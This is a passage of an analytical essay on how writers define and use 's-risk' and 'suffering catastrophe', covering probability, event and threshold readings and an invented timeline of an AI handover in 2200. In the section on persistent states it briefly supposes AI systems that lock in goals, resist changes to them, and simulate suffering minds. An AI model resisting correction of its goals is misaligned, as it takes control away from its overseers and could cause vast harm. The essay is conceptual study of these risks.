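Suppose a civilisation is about to send capsules of simple organisms to other planets, and there is a 1% chance that this will eventually fill those planets with starving animals, whose suffering would be large enough to meet every definition. Under Althaus and Gloor's old definition, the s-risk is the event that would bring about the suffering, which might be the evolution of animals millions of years after the launch. Under their current definition, it is the 1% chance of that event. Under Baumann's 2022 definition, it is the whole scenario, from the launch to the starvation. In Daniel's main text, the best candidate is the situation in which the capsules are ready to launch.

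These are four different things, but everyone would agree that there is an s-risk. Suppose the civilisation then cancels the launch and destroys the capsules, so that the chance falls to zero. Under the current definition, the s-risk no longer exists. Under the old one, the answer is less clear, because the evolution of starving animals on those planets is still an event that would bring about vast suffering, even though it won't happen. People would probably say the civilisation had prevented the s-risk, as one might prevent a war, rather than reduced it to zero.

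The definitions also differ if the probability rises to 100%. Suppose the launch goes ahead and scientists later establish beyond doubt that the animals will evolve and starve. People don't normally speak of a risk when the bad event is certain, so on the current definition there is arguably no longer an s-risk. On the old definition and Baumann's 2022 definition, there still is one.

The definitions therefore disagree most clearly when the probability is zero or one. Almost all writing about s-risks concerns probabilities between those, where there is both a chance of vast suffering and a possible event that would cause it. This may be why nobody seems to have needed to choose between the definitions.

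### How the same authors use the term

Definitions alone do not settle what "s-risk" refers to, because most of the authors above do not keep to theirs. Althaus and Gloor define suffering risks as "risks of events", but they then say that an event that would create 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones "constitutes an s-risk". By their definition, the s-risk should be the risk of that event, not the event itself. The sentence fits their old definition, so it may be left over from an earlier version of the essay.

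The revision probably doesn't explain every such case. Later in the essay, Althaus and Gloor conclude that "the probability of risks of astronomical suffering" is significant, and warn against underestimating it. They clearly mean the probability of the suffering, since it wouldn't take several pages of argument to show that there is some chance of it. They also describe these risks as lying "in the distant future". The suffering may be far away, but the chance of it exists now and is why they want people to act now.

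Daniel uses the term in more ways than anyone else. When he concludes that "s-risk is not negligibly small", the surrounding discussion shows that he means a probability. Elsewhere he considers what would follow "if s-risks turned out to have probability zero", which treats them as possible events. He also imagines an AI system that shuts itself down after 1,000 years by default, and says that this would "prevent long-lasting s-risk". Here the term refers to the suffering itself. If the AI had a 5% chance of causing vast suffering in its first century, the shutdown would limit how long the suffering lasted but leave that 5% unchanged.

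A passage on Daniel's page that he or a colleague revised in 2019 describes suffering on an astronomical scale as "the realisation of an s-risk". This separates the risk from the suffering, much as Donato and Barton separate the risk to Paul from his injury. It is consistent with Daniel's definitions, but not with his remark that the *Black Mirror* story "wasn't an s-risk". He seems to mean that the story didn't qualify because it had only one victim. If it had involved a vast number of uploaded minds, presumably the story, or what happens in it, would have been an s-risk.

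In his introduction, Baumann writes that s-risks "can materialize in any number of unrelated ways". That verb fits either sense, but he then says that unforeseen scenarios may make up a significant fraction of s-risks, which makes sense only if s-risks are scenarios. He also proposes measuring how serious a risk is by its expected value, which is its scope multiplied by its probability. The risk in this calculation must be the scenario, because it has both a scope and a probability.

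Baumann's classification of s-risks also treats them as events. He calls an s-risk "incidental" if an efficient solution to some problem happens to involve a lot of suffering, and "agential" if someone actively wants to cause harm. DiGiovanni credits Baumann with a further category of "natural" s-risks, which arise without anyone's intervention. These categories depend on who caused the suffering and why, so they apply directly to events and only indirectly to the probability of those events.

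DiGiovanni starts from Althaus and Gloor's revised definition, then describes s-risks as things "in which large numbers of future beings undergo intense involuntary suffering". This describes an event, since beings can't undergo suffering in a mere chance. He also writes that AI systems with certain goals could create "enough suffering to constitute an s-risk", and that an AI might "cause an s-risk" without wanting to. If enough suffering constitutes an s-risk, then the s-risk exists once the suffering does. This is the actual-event sense, although DiGiovanni is describing something an AI might do and does not claim that it has happened.

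He uses the possible-event sense again when he writes that the worst s-risks seem "much less likely" than risks of human extinction. He is comparing how likely vast suffering is with how likely extinction is, so "risks" means the disasters in both cases. When he discusses reducing s-risks "by a significant amount", the phrase is ambiguous in the same way as in the earlier example of two policies.

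In one version of the LessWrong page on s-risks, filling the universe with mildly unhappy experiences "would be an s-risk". In a later version, the example is filling it with experiences of severe suffering, which "would likely be an s-risk". Both versions use the term for something that an AI or a civilisation does, not for the chance that it will do it. The page also has a table that sorts cases into suffering risks and non-suffering risks. Its cells briefly describe futures, such as one in which an AI wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations.

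Grey and Segerie don't use "s-risk" to mean the suffering itself, but they come close to this usage with "catastrophic risks", which they define as risks that threaten a large part of the world's population but allow for eventual recovery. Their historical examples are the Black Death and the 1918 flu pandemic, both disasters that have already happened. A student who learned the term from this chapter might reasonably suppose that vast suffering, if it ever came about, would be a historical example of an s-risk.

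The definitions of "s-risk" differ more than its usage does. Even writers who define an s-risk as a chance soon use the term for an event. They discuss what might cause vast suffering, how long it would last, how bad it would be and how likely it is. These are all questions about an event, and "s-risk" is the shortest term available for it. The full phrase, "an event that brings about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", is too long to keep repeating.

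### Whether anyone states a convention

Sotala and Gloor come closest to stating a rule for using the term. They call the possibility a "suffering risk" and what might come about a "suffering outcome". They distinguish several kinds of suffering outcome, such as one in which people with mostly unhappy lives outnumber those with mostly happy ones. Their section headings follow the same usage, with one section on suffering outcomes that a superintelligence could prevent and another on those it may cause. They also write that "a suffering outcome does manifest itself", where others might say that an s-risk occurs.

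The distinction also helps them set out their argument. They give three conditions a risk must meet to deserve attention: its outcome must be severe enough, the risk must have a reasonable probability of being realised, and there must be some way to reduce the outcome's probability or severity. They treat severity as a property of the outcome, so the reader knows what would become less severe if the work succeeded.

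Even so, they never say that they will reserve "suffering risk" for the possibility, and they don't always do so. In a later section, they write that for many value systems suffering risks are "some of the worst possible outcomes", which is the usage their terminology was meant to prevent. A caption describes the worst suffering risks as those that "affect everyone and subject people to hellish conditions", which only an event or its cause could do.

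In another version of the abstract, Sotala and Gloor wrote that superintelligent AI can "be a suffering risk", which uses the term for the source of the danger. They may have noticed this problem themselves, since the published version instead describes the AI as "the cause of suffering risks". This is clearer about the AI's role, but it leaves open whether the AI causes the suffering or only makes it possible.

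By contrast, the LessWrong page describes most existential risks as "of the form" that some event E happens and drastically reduces the number of conscious experiences in the future. Applied to s-risks, this form would give "some event E happens that brings about vast suffering", which describes a possible event and includes no probability. This is a useful way to state what a risk is about, because one can then ask how likely E is and how bad it would be. But the page makes the remark in passing, to explain why some existential risks are frightening for a different reason, and its own definition of s-risks doesn't follow this form.

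### Whether context is enough

These differences in usage are usually harmless because context shows what people mean. When DiGiovanni refers to the probability of s-risks, readers don't take him to mean the probability of a probability. When Daniel says that s-risk is not negligibly small, he has just been discussing how likely various futures are, so readers can tell that he means a probability. Readers can also understand uses that fit none of the three senses. According to the EA Forum page, 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, rates s-risks as a "potential highest priority area". An area is neither a chance nor an event, but the phrase obviously refers to work on the problem.

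The reply also explains how people in the field could use the term for years without much confusion. Daniel's audience wanted to know whether preventing vast suffering was a good use of their time. That depended on how likely the suffering was, how bad it would be and whether anyone could do something about it, not on which of these "s-risk" referred to.

Some sentences remain unclear even in context. Baumann writes that large numbers of artificial minds, combined with a foreseeable lack of concern for them, present "a severe s-risk". "Severe" might mean that the suffering would be terrible or that it is quite likely. The context fits both readings, because large numbers of minds would make the suffering greater and a foreseeable lack of concern would make it more likely. Suppose one scenario has a 20% chance of causing 1,000 units of suffering, and another has a 1% chance of causing 20,000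 units. Both have an expected value of 200 units. The second s-risk is twenty times as severe if "severe" describes the amount of suffering, but the first is twenty times as severe if it describes the probability.

A more important case is DiGiovanni's discussion of persistent states, which last for a very long time, or forever, once the world enters them. He argues that people could reduce s-risks by steering the world away from some of these states and towards others, and warns that it might be difficult to prevent a gradual drift towards "persistent states with s-risks". Suppose the world could settle into one of two lasting political orders, one with a 30% chance that vast suffering will ever occur and the other with a 3% chance. If an s-risk is the chance of vast suffering, both are persistent states with s-risks, and people can at most choose the one with the lower chance. If an s-risk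 is the suffering itself, a state has an s-risk only if the suffering actually occurs, so it may turn out that neither state has one.

DiGiovanni's other phrases suggest different answers. He writes that some persistent states may be more "prone to s-risks" than others and could have different "probabilities of s-risks", which makes the s-risk something that might happen within the state. Elsewhere, he contrasts "futures with s-risks" with futures in which humans go extinct. Extinction actually happens in the second group, so the suffering presumably happens in the first. "Persistent states with s-risks" therefore probably means states in which vast suffering either occurs or is especially likely to occur. Someone estimating how much good it would do to avoid such a state would need to know which he meant.

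Context helps least in a definition, because people consult definitions when they don't yet know what a word means. People also quote definitions without the surrounding text, as DiGiovanni does with Althaus and Gloor's. A reader who sees only the quotation learns that s-risks are risks of certain events, but misses the example a few lines later in the original essay, where an event is itself an s-risk. If they then find the old definition in a 2017 text, they will see the same essay cited for both definitions.

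## Separate names for the risk and the event, and when the event has happened

The risk and the event would be harder to confuse if the event had its own name. Writers on existential risk call the event an "existential catastrophe", and writers on s-risk could adopt a separate name too. This would make it clear when someone is talking about the event, but it wouldn't settle when the event has happened. Vast suffering could take centuries to build up, and the decision that made it almost inevitable might come long before anyone suffers.

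### Existential risk and existential catastrophe

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens this destruction. If a nuclear war has a 3% chance of ending civilisation for good, the catastrophe is the end of civilisation and the risk, on the natural reading, is the 3% chance of it.

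Ord's wording, however, only clarifies what "catastrophe" means. Like Bostrom, he doesn't explain what a risk is, and the verb "threatens" suits a source of danger, such as a war, better than a probability, such as 3%. Bostrom used the same verb when he revised his definition in 2012, calling an existential risk "one that threatens" premature extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential.

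Michael Aird quotes these definitions in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* (2020) and states the distinction more firmly. He writes that an existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe occurring, not the destruction of humanity's potential itself. He calls the distinction arguably obvious but often overlooked. He says people use "existential risk" for both the risk and the catastrophe, and relatively rarely use "existential catastrophe" at all. Aird wrote the post for the research group Convergence Analysis, mainly to summarise existing ideas.

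Aird's example of the confusion comes from a paper on pandemics by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who assume that each global pandemic arising from a certain kind of research has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". This could mean that one such pandemic in ten thousand would cause extinction. It could also mean that one in ten thousand would create a risk of extinction, and if that risk were 1%, the chance of extinction from each pandemic would be only one in a million. Simon Beard and colleagues, whom Aird quotes, point out that the second reading is implausible because any global pandemic surely carries at least some risk of extinction. Readers can therefore work out the meaning, but they wouldn't have to if Millett and Snyder-Beattie had written "existential catastrophe".

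Aird's post is best read as a recommendation, since he doesn't claim that "risk" can only mean a chance. He explains in a footnote that when he implies one meaning of a term is correct, he means that it is useful, standard or consistent with explicit definitions. Others have followed the same convention. The EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* page defines the catastrophe as an event. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves writes that an existential risk is a risk of an existential catastrophe, and that the catastrophe is "a particular type of possible event".

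The pair of names separates the chance from the event, but "catastrophe" can still refer either to something that might happen or to something that has happened, as the word "possible" shows. This causes little trouble because the verb usually shows which one the speaker means, as it does with "earthquake".

### "Suffering catastrophe"

About three months later, Aird, posting as MichaelA (2020), proposed a matching name for s-risks in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*. He defined a "suffering catastrophe" as the realisation of an s-risk, that is, "an event or process involving suffering on an astronomical scale". The words "or process" are useful because vast suffering need not be a single event. One of his examples is a stable global dictatorship under which billions of people live in slavery-like conditions in every generation.

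If the event is called a "suffering catastrophe", then "If an s-risk occurs, it may last for millions of years" becomes "If a suffering catastrophe occurs, it may last for millions of years". The s-risk is then the chance of such a catastrophe, and an agreement that makes the catastrophe less likely reduces the s-risk. DiGiovanni would have to replace "persistent states with s-risks" with either "persistent states with suffering catastrophes" or "persistent states with a high risk of suffering catastrophes", and readers would know which he meant.

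In July 2020, Aird quoted an older opening definition from the written version of Daniel's talk, about an adverse outcome that "would bring about" suffering. In 2022, he added a note that the page now defined s-risks as "risks of events that bring about" suffering. The definition therefore probably changed after the June 2019 update.

Few people seem to have adopted "suffering catastrophe". Aird thanked Baumann and an "Anthony D", presumably DiGiovanni, for feedback on the post, but Baumann's 2022 book defines s-risks as scenarios, and DiGiovanni's 2023 guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk describes AI systems that might "cause an s-risk". The EA Forum page on s-risks doesn't include "suffering catastrophe" among its related entries. One reader objected to the term in 2022 because it depends on one's moral values. On a sufficiently negative view, even a universe of happy people who are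 occasionally melancholy would qualify. This objection is to the vagueness of "astronomical", so it applies equally to "s-risk".

The name may have failed to spread because it is longer than "s-risk" and has no familiar abbreviation. But it is still needed. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) opens with Althaus and Gloor's current definition of s-risks as "risks of events", while a later answer about existential risk uses the old definition, "events that would bring about suffering". The page was evidently updated at least once after 2017, and whoever updated it either missed the second definition or saw no conflict between the two.

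### Why "hellish existential catastrophe" means something else

According to the EA Forum's *Hellish existential catastrophe* page, a hellish existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential and also "creates negative value on an astronomical scale". The term is not a synonym for "suffering catastrophe", although it looks like one. Some people call such an event a "hyperexistential catastrophe". For that name, the page cites a talk Bostrom gave in July 2014, about two years before "s-risk" came into use.

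An event must therefore meet two conditions to be hellish in this sense. If an AI system wiped out humanity and then ran countless simulations full of suffering minds, it would meet both. Extinction followed by an empty universe would meet only the condition about potential, because it would destroy humanity's potential without creating anything bad.

Greaves describes an unrealistic case that meets only the other condition, although she uses it for a different purpose. In the 21st century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people, more than one would expect to live after 2200, and tortures them throughout their lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life returns to normal. This is plainly a suffering catastrophe, but humanity can still achieve whatever it could have achieved before, so it isn't a hellish existential catastrophe on the usual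 understanding of "potential".

The difference affects estimates of probability. Suppose there is a 3% chance of vast suffering, and humanity recovers completely in one third of those cases. The probability of a suffering catastrophe is then 3%, but that of a hellish existential catastrophe is 2%. Someone who treated the two terms as synonyms would ignore every catastrophe from which humanity recovers, however many beings suffered in it. "Negative value" is also broader than suffering, since a person might think that injustice or the destruction of nature is bad even if nobody suffers from it.

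### Catastrophes that nobody notices

Aird argues that an existential catastrophe could be slow, or could fail to look like a catastrophe at all, although people tend to picture a sudden event such as a nuclear war or the release of an engineered virus. He draws on Ord's discussion of climate change, where the main concern is that people might make a much later disaster almost certain. Ord writes that the moment when they do so could still be "the time of the existential catastrophe". When he estimates the chance of catastrophe within a century, he asks whether the point of no return will come within that time.

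Ord compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer immediately, but the decision may already have made a bad outcome inevitable. He also imagines worlds where people never recognise some important kind of injustice and so perpetuate it. The people who brought about such a world might have wanted it, and its inhabitants might never realise that anything had gone wrong.

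If the same rule applied to s-risks, a suffering catastrophe could happen before anyone suffered, which sounds odd. When humanity loses its potential, its prospects get worse immediately, even if daily life goes on as before, but suffering can't occur until somebody experiences it. Ord's rule may therefore suit existential catastrophes better than suffering catastrophes.

### Judging an event by its results

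Greaves distinguishes ex post definitions, which depend on what an event actually leads to, from ex ante definitions, which depend on what one could expect of it beforehand. On her ex post definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value by how much would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The measure includes the effects humans have on other animals, but not the pleasures of aliens whom nobody ever contacts.

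Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world with the help of AI and seems almost certain to last forever. On the ex post definition, people who live through the takeover can't be sure it is an existential catastrophe, even though they would naturally call it one. The regime might still collapse, and if it does so soon enough, the takeover was never an existential catastrophe. They can still speak of existential risk, since that depends on how likely the loss is, not on whether it happens.

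The ex post definition also implies that a seemingly harmless act can be an existential catastrophe. Greaves imagines someone helping a stranger across the road. This slightly changes other people's lives, which changes who is later born, and a century later leads to a permanent dictatorship. She finds it "arguably a little strange" but not necessarily wrong to count helping the stranger as an existential catastrophe. It doesn't follow that anyone should have tried to prevent the act, because for all anyone knew, refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster.

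Greaves rejects the possible reply that an existential catastrophe must contain its own harm. The tsunami of 26 December 2004 meets this requirement, because the deaths are part of what people mean by "the tsunami", while helping someone across a road doesn't, because it isn't harmful in itself. But most of the value that existential catastrophes destroy lies in the distant future, and on any natural view of where an event begins and ends, this loss comes after the event. The requirement would therefore exclude even human extinction and permanent dictatorship, which are standard examples of existential catastrophes.

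Greaves doesn't discuss s-risks, but her objection is much weaker for them. The harm in a suffering catastrophe is the suffering itself, much as the harm in the tsunami was the deaths. If animals starve on a million planets, their starvation can be part of the catastrophe even if it goes on for millions of years. Launching the capsules that carried life to those planets would be a cause of the catastrophe, but not the catastrophe itself. So a definition can require a suffering catastrophe to include its own harm and still cover all the standard examples.

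### Judging an event by what to expect

Greaves also considers excluding the walk across the road by requiring that an event lead to its bad results by a reasonably predictable route. She notes that this is already close to an ex ante definition, and that it may be more natural to use one openly. Under her preferred definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently removes a large part of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests that "large" might mean 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

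In one of her cases, a global dictatorship is very likely to last until humanity goes extinct, but there is a chance of about 1% that people will overthrow it. Suppose the future was worth 100 units before the takeover, and would be worth 100 again if the regime fell and nothing if it lasted. The expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit. The takeover has therefore destroyed 99% of the expected value, and counts as an existential catastrophe even if people later escape.

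Definitions that refer to potential are also ex ante, but they may give a different answer. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, it is 100 units both before and after the takeover, because the regime might fall. Greaves thinks this shows that the definition is too strict. She adds that hardly anything becomes completely impossible, since a freak quantum fluctuation could restore even an extinct species.

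Greaves also considers measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course of action. But many existential catastrophes are worrying because nobody expects humanity to follow that course, so this measure would leave out cases it should include. She concludes that "potential" is best understood as equivalent to expected value, and that using expected value directly is less confusing. Ord deliberately leaves open exactly how possible futures determine humanity's potential.

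### Whose probabilities count

An expected value depends on probabilities, and people may disagree about those. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which are those that a person's evidence supports, whether or not the person works them out correctly. She points out that if we used whatever probabilities a person happens to have in mind, a bad day or even a tingle in the little finger could wrongly count as an existential catastrophe, because it might make that person much more pessimistic about humanity.

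Even evidential probabilities cause problems if one only tracks how they change over time. After human extinction, nobody is left to have evidence. In a case that Greaves calls *Secret lock-in*, a dictatorship takes over the world and uses AI to make itself permanent, but only its inner circle knows that it is permanent. Everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. If they later discover the truth, their estimate of the future's value will collapse then, although the disaster happened when the regime took over.

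Greaves therefore asks how the expected value changes if you suppose that an event happens. There are two ways to suppose this. The first, called conditioning, is to treat the event as something you have learned. If you learn that a barometer has fallen, you should think a storm more likely, because falling barometers are evidence of storms. The second, which Greaves calls counterfactual imaging, is to consider what would happen if the event occurred. If the barometer fell, the weather would stay the same, because barometers don't cause storms.

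With conditioning, discovering the dictatorship's secret would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it is strong evidence that the future will be bad. Imaging avoids this result, because finding out that the regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, and Greaves prefers imaging for this reason. She admits that one could accept the result of conditioning, since it wouldn't lead people to spend their resources badly.

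Her approach has difficulty with catastrophes that everyone already knows about. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and people knew this at once, their probabilities in 2023 already take it into account, so supposing it happened doesn't change them. Nobody in 2023, it seems, could then truthfully call the takeover an existential catastrophe. One answer is to use the probabilities people had before 2010, so that the takeover was a catastrophe relative to that time.

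The other option is to use objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. Greaves means the kind of chance used in ordinary descriptions of people and politics, such as President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". If we use these chances, the secret dictatorship is a catastrophe from the moment it becomes permanent. But the chance of an event can differ between psychology, biology and other levels of description, and it isn't clear which level to use. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities because this makes objective chances "unhelpfully complicated".

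### One timeline and four possible dates

Nobody seems to have applied Greaves's distinction to s-risks in print. Applying it means replacing the loss of value with vast suffering, and an invented timeline shows what difference the distinction makes. Suppose a civilisation has a 5% chance of ever causing vast suffering. In 2200, it gives permanent control of its computers to an AI system whose goals take no account of the minds it might simulate. This is a persistent state, and it raises the probability of vast suffering to 90%. In the bad outcome, the system starts simulating suffering minds in 2300, and nobody can stop it from then on. The simulations produce 4 units of suffering a year until 2550, or 1,000 units in total. If suffering counts as vast once the total passes 600 units, it becomes vast in 2450.

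If the s-risk materialises when the suffering itself becomes vast, the date is 2450. This fits Aird's definition of a suffering catastrophe and DiGiovanni's phrase "enough suffering to constitute an s-risk". One could also say that the catastrophe began in 2300, just as historians say the Thirty Years' War began in 1618. People in 1618 knew they were at war but not that it would last thirty years. Similarly, people in 2300 could see that minds were suffering, but the suffering wouldn't yet have been vast.

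An ex post definition modelled on Greaves's would count any event that in fact brings about vast suffering, so the s-risk materialises in 2200. Nobody can be sure of this at the time, because there is still a 10% chance that the suffering never comes. Other events may also count. If two of the system's designers met by chance in 2150 and would never have built it otherwise, their meeting also brought about vast suffering. To exclude the meeting, the definition would have to require a predictable connection between the event and the suffering, or require the event to contain its own harm. The second requirement would also exclude the handover, so that only the suffering itself would count.

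On an ex ante definition, the s-risk materialises when expected suffering rises sharply. Before 2200, expected suffering is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units. The handover in 2200 raises it to 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 units, an increase of 850. If a sharp rise means more than half of the 1,000 units, this definition also gives 2200 as the date. When the simulations begin in 2300, expected suffering rises only from 900 to 1,000 units, so the start of the suffering itself doesn't count as a catastrophe.

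The result changes if a large increase means more than 90% of the 1,000 units. The handover adds 850 units and the start of the simulations adds 100, so neither is large enough, even though together they add 950. Vast suffering would then occur without any single event counting as the s-risk materialising. One of Greaves's own definitions avoids this problem by comparing the objective chances at two times. If that definition were adapted to suffering, the s-risk would count as having materialised at some point between 2199 and 2300.

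Ord's point of no return gives another date, which is strictly 2300, because people can still hope to avoid vast suffering until the simulations begin. But Ord allows for "some remote chance of recovery" after an existential catastrophe, so someone who considered a 10% chance remote could choose 2200.

| What counts as the s-risk materialising | If vast suffering follows | If it never comes |
|---|---|---|
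| Suffering reaches the required amount | 2450 | never |
| An event in fact brings about vast suffering | 2200 | never |
| The last chance to avoid vast suffering disappears | 2300 | never |
| Expected suffering rises by more than half of the 1,000 units | 2200 | 2200 |

The date may also depend on what people know. Suppose nobody in 2200 realises how dangerous the system is, and an engineer discovers in 2260 that its goals can't be changed. If one uses people's probability estimates, the s-risk materialises in 2260, although the engineer has made nothing worse, whereas if one uses objective chances, it materialises in 2200.

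With evidential probabilities and imaging, the discovery doesn't count, but the answer for 2200 depends on how the event is described. Described as "the civilisation hands its computers to an AI system", it might raise expected suffering only slightly, given the evidence at the time. Described as "the civilisation hands its computers to a system with unchangeable and callous goals", it would raise expected suffering a great deal.

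### If the 10% case comes true

Now suppose that in 2290 a fault destroys the AI system before it has simulated anyone, and the probability of vast suffering falls back to 5%. On every definition in the table except the ex ante one, no s-risk has materialised, so people who announced in 2250 that one had, because they expected the handover to cause vast suffering, were mistaken. Their prediction was still reasonable and had a 90% chance of being right.

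On the ex ante definition, an s-risk materialised in 2200, whatever happened later. In the corresponding case for existential risk, people unexpectedly escape from a dictatorship. Greaves notes that we can describe this as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt's term for an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future. This description explains why preventing the takeover was worth great effort, even though the takeover did much less harm than expected.

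The same description works less well for suffering. It would mean that the civilisation went through a suffering catastrophe in 2200 in which nobody suffered. It seems better to say that the handover greatly increased the s-risk in 2200 and that the fault reduced it again in 2290. This describes the same changes in expected suffering and reserves "suffering catastrophe" for cases with victims.

For anyone who wants to prevent the suffering, the most important date is 2200, when it is locked in. Saying that the s-risk materialises only in 2450 may therefore wrongly suggest that nothing serious happens before then. Giving both dates, one for the lock-in and one for the suffering, avoids this impression.

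### Acting before the suffering begins

In his guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni uses persistent states to answer the common objection that the distant future depends on too many unknown factors for people to tell which actions would reduce s-risks. He replies that people may not need to predict the distant future in detail. If the world could soon enter one of several persistent states, and some are more likely than others to lead to vast suffering, it would be enough to know how present actions affect which state comes about. On the timeline, someone in 2190 would need to predict the handover ten years later and know that it was dangerous, but wouldn't have to foresee how the simulations would run.

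DiGiovanni describes the dangerous state as one that locks in conditions for "eventual large-scale suffering", so the lock-in comes before the suffering. His main example is an AI system that defeats its competitors and prevents anyone from changing its goals. He argues that a system with goals of its own would tend to protect them, because a future in which it pursued different goals would usually be worse by the standards of its current ones.

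He also warns that the world might drift into a bad persistent state, in which case there may be no handover to prevent. Suppose the probability of vast suffering rises from 5% to 90% in seventeen steps of five percentage points, one each decade. Expected suffering increases by 850 units overall, but by only 50 at each step. A definition that requires one event with a large effect would not cover this rise, because no single step looks like a catastrophe. The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a similar failure, in which there may be no moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. Aird thinks this failure would count as an existential catastrophe.

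In his FAQ, Baumann considers whether to leave s-risks to future generations, who will probably know more. He replies that thinking about s-risks "only as they start to materialize" isn't enough, because society may by then be "locked in" to a path that ends badly. This makes sense only if an s-risk starts to materialise after the lock-in, when the suffering begins or is about to. On the ex ante definition, it materialises at the lock-in itself, which would leave no later stage at which people could discover that they had waited too long.

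The timeline shows both the strength and the limits of his argument. A civilisation that refuses the handover in 2199 keeps expected suffering at 50 units instead of 900. By 2250, people know far more about the AI system and might, with luck, use that knowledge to disable it. A one in three chance of preventing the suffering altogether would reduce expected suffering from 900 to 600 units. People who wait until the simulations begin in 2300 will know exactly what they should have prevented, but will be unable to reduce it.

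## How much suffering an s-risk requires

Published definitions of "s-risk" don't include a numerical threshold for vast suffering like the 600 units assumed in the timeline of the AI system. Older definitions compare the suffering with all the suffering that has occurred on Earth so far, while the current definition from the Center on Long-Term Risk compares it with the suffering people should expect in the future, so the same event can meet one test but not the other.

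### Comparison with the past

Under the older definitions, the suffering must vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far. We can call this the absolute threshold. Let S be the amount of suffering an event would bring about, H the amount that has occurred on Earth up to now, and k a number large enough to justify the word "vastly". An event passes the absolute threshold if

S ≥ k × H.

Nobody seems to have proposed a value for k. The examples below use 100 and measure suffering in units of H, all past suffering on Earth, so an event must involve at least 100 units to meet the threshold.

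The amount of suffering in one such unit is very hard to estimate. Counting only humans and farm animals gives a far smaller figure than including hundreds of millions of years of wild animals, and the estimate also depends heavily on whether insects can suffer. This uncertainty doesn't matter for some scenarios. If people settled 10,000 planets and each went on to have a history like Earth's, with the same kinds of animals, the total would be about 10,000 units whether or not insects can suffer. One reader of the old definition raised a similar case, in which people turn many planets into near-copies of the modern Earth. The number of planets alone would be enough to pass the threshold, even if no one there were worse off than people and animals are now.

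The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst* mentions an oppressive global dictatorship that nobody can escape or reform, but points out that not every dystopia is an s-risk, because the suffering must be astronomical in scale. A dictatorship might cause that much suffering by spreading to other planets, for example, or, strictly speaking, by lasting long enough. One that caused 1 unit of suffering on Earth every 10,000 years would cause 100 units in a million years, but only 0.01 units if it collapsed after a century.

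Because of the words "so far", H grows as more suffering occurs on Earth. If a disaster on Earth caused 1,000 units of suffering, H would rise from 1 to 1,001, and a second disaster of the same size would no longer exceed all past suffering. If the first disaster had happened on Mars, H would still be 1, because the definition mentions only Earth. Presumably nobody intended this, and fixing H at today's level would avoid it.

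### Comparison with the expected future

The current definition requires suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", and "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. Baumann repeats this explanation in his FAQ. Let T be the expected amount of future suffering. If the suffering could come from several scenarios with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and sizes S₁, S₂ and so on, then

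T = p₁ × S₁ + p₂ × S₂ + …

An event passes the relative threshold if

S ≥ c × T,

where c is the smallest fraction that counts as significant. Althaus and Gloor don't give a value for c either. The examples below use 10%.

Althaus and Gloor include only "action-relevant" suffering in T. In a footnote to his guide for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni defines this as suffering over which Earth-originating intelligent life may have some control. Without this restriction, suffering that nobody from Earth can affect could keep an event from counting as an s-risk. Suppose that creatures in galaxies too distant to reach from Earth will experience 10 billion units of suffering. An event that caused 1 million units on planets within reach would amount to only 0.01% of the total, too little to be an s-risk.

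"Some control" is a weak condition. Animals on a planet that a future civilisation could reach would meet it, even if nobody today knows how to help them. Gloor separates the question of whether something is an s-risk from whether people can do anything practical about it.

Read literally, the restriction applies to T but not to S. An event that caused 10 billion units of suffering in an unreachable galaxy would then easily pass the threshold, because T leaves out that galaxy. Althaus and Gloor presumably want to exclude unreachable suffering from both S and T.

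### Why the center changed its definition

In late 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation, which then ran the Foundational Research Institute, announced a fund for reducing the worst s-risks from AI. The announcement, *Launching the EAF Fund*, originally equated s-risks with "worst-case risks". A reader objected in the comments that Althaus and Gloor's example of an s-risk, a future with far more happy beings than unhappy ones, would be an amazing outcome. One of the fund's managers replied that they were already considering a change, and that it probably made more sense for the term to cover only the few percent of scenarios that account for most of the expected suffering. This proposal assumes that expected suffering is concentrated in a few scenarios.

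Gloor, who was involved in the change, later gave two reasons for it. First, the old definition covered events that would not be a plausible priority even for people who care about suffering above all else. Calling these events s-risks could give the impression that s-risks in general don't matter much. Second, if a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants sometimes have headaches counts as an s-risk, people may think they are being asked to prevent the utopia, which the center never meant.

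The headaches could pass the absolute threshold. If each of a billion planets had headaches amounting to a millionth of a unit, the total would be 1,000 units, or ten times the threshold.

According to Gloor, the relative threshold ensures that s-risks are always a top priority for people who focus on suffering in the long-term future, as long as something can be done about them. He also wanted s-risks to be more than negligible when people with different values divide up their efforts.

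However, he kept the absolute threshold. On his account, the suffering must be astronomical in scope as well as significant relative to other expected suffering. His example of "astronomical" is more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. That is a much lower threshold than "vastly exceeding" that amount, since even slightly more would qualify.

Having both tests matters if the future is likely to contain very little suffering. If T is only 0.001 units, an event of 0.01 units would be ten times as large as T but involve only a hundredth of the suffering in Earth's past. It would pass the relative threshold but fail Gloor's other requirement. The word "cosmically" in the definition may be meant to exclude such cases, but Althaus and Gloor explain only "significant".

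### Two scenarios and one safeguard

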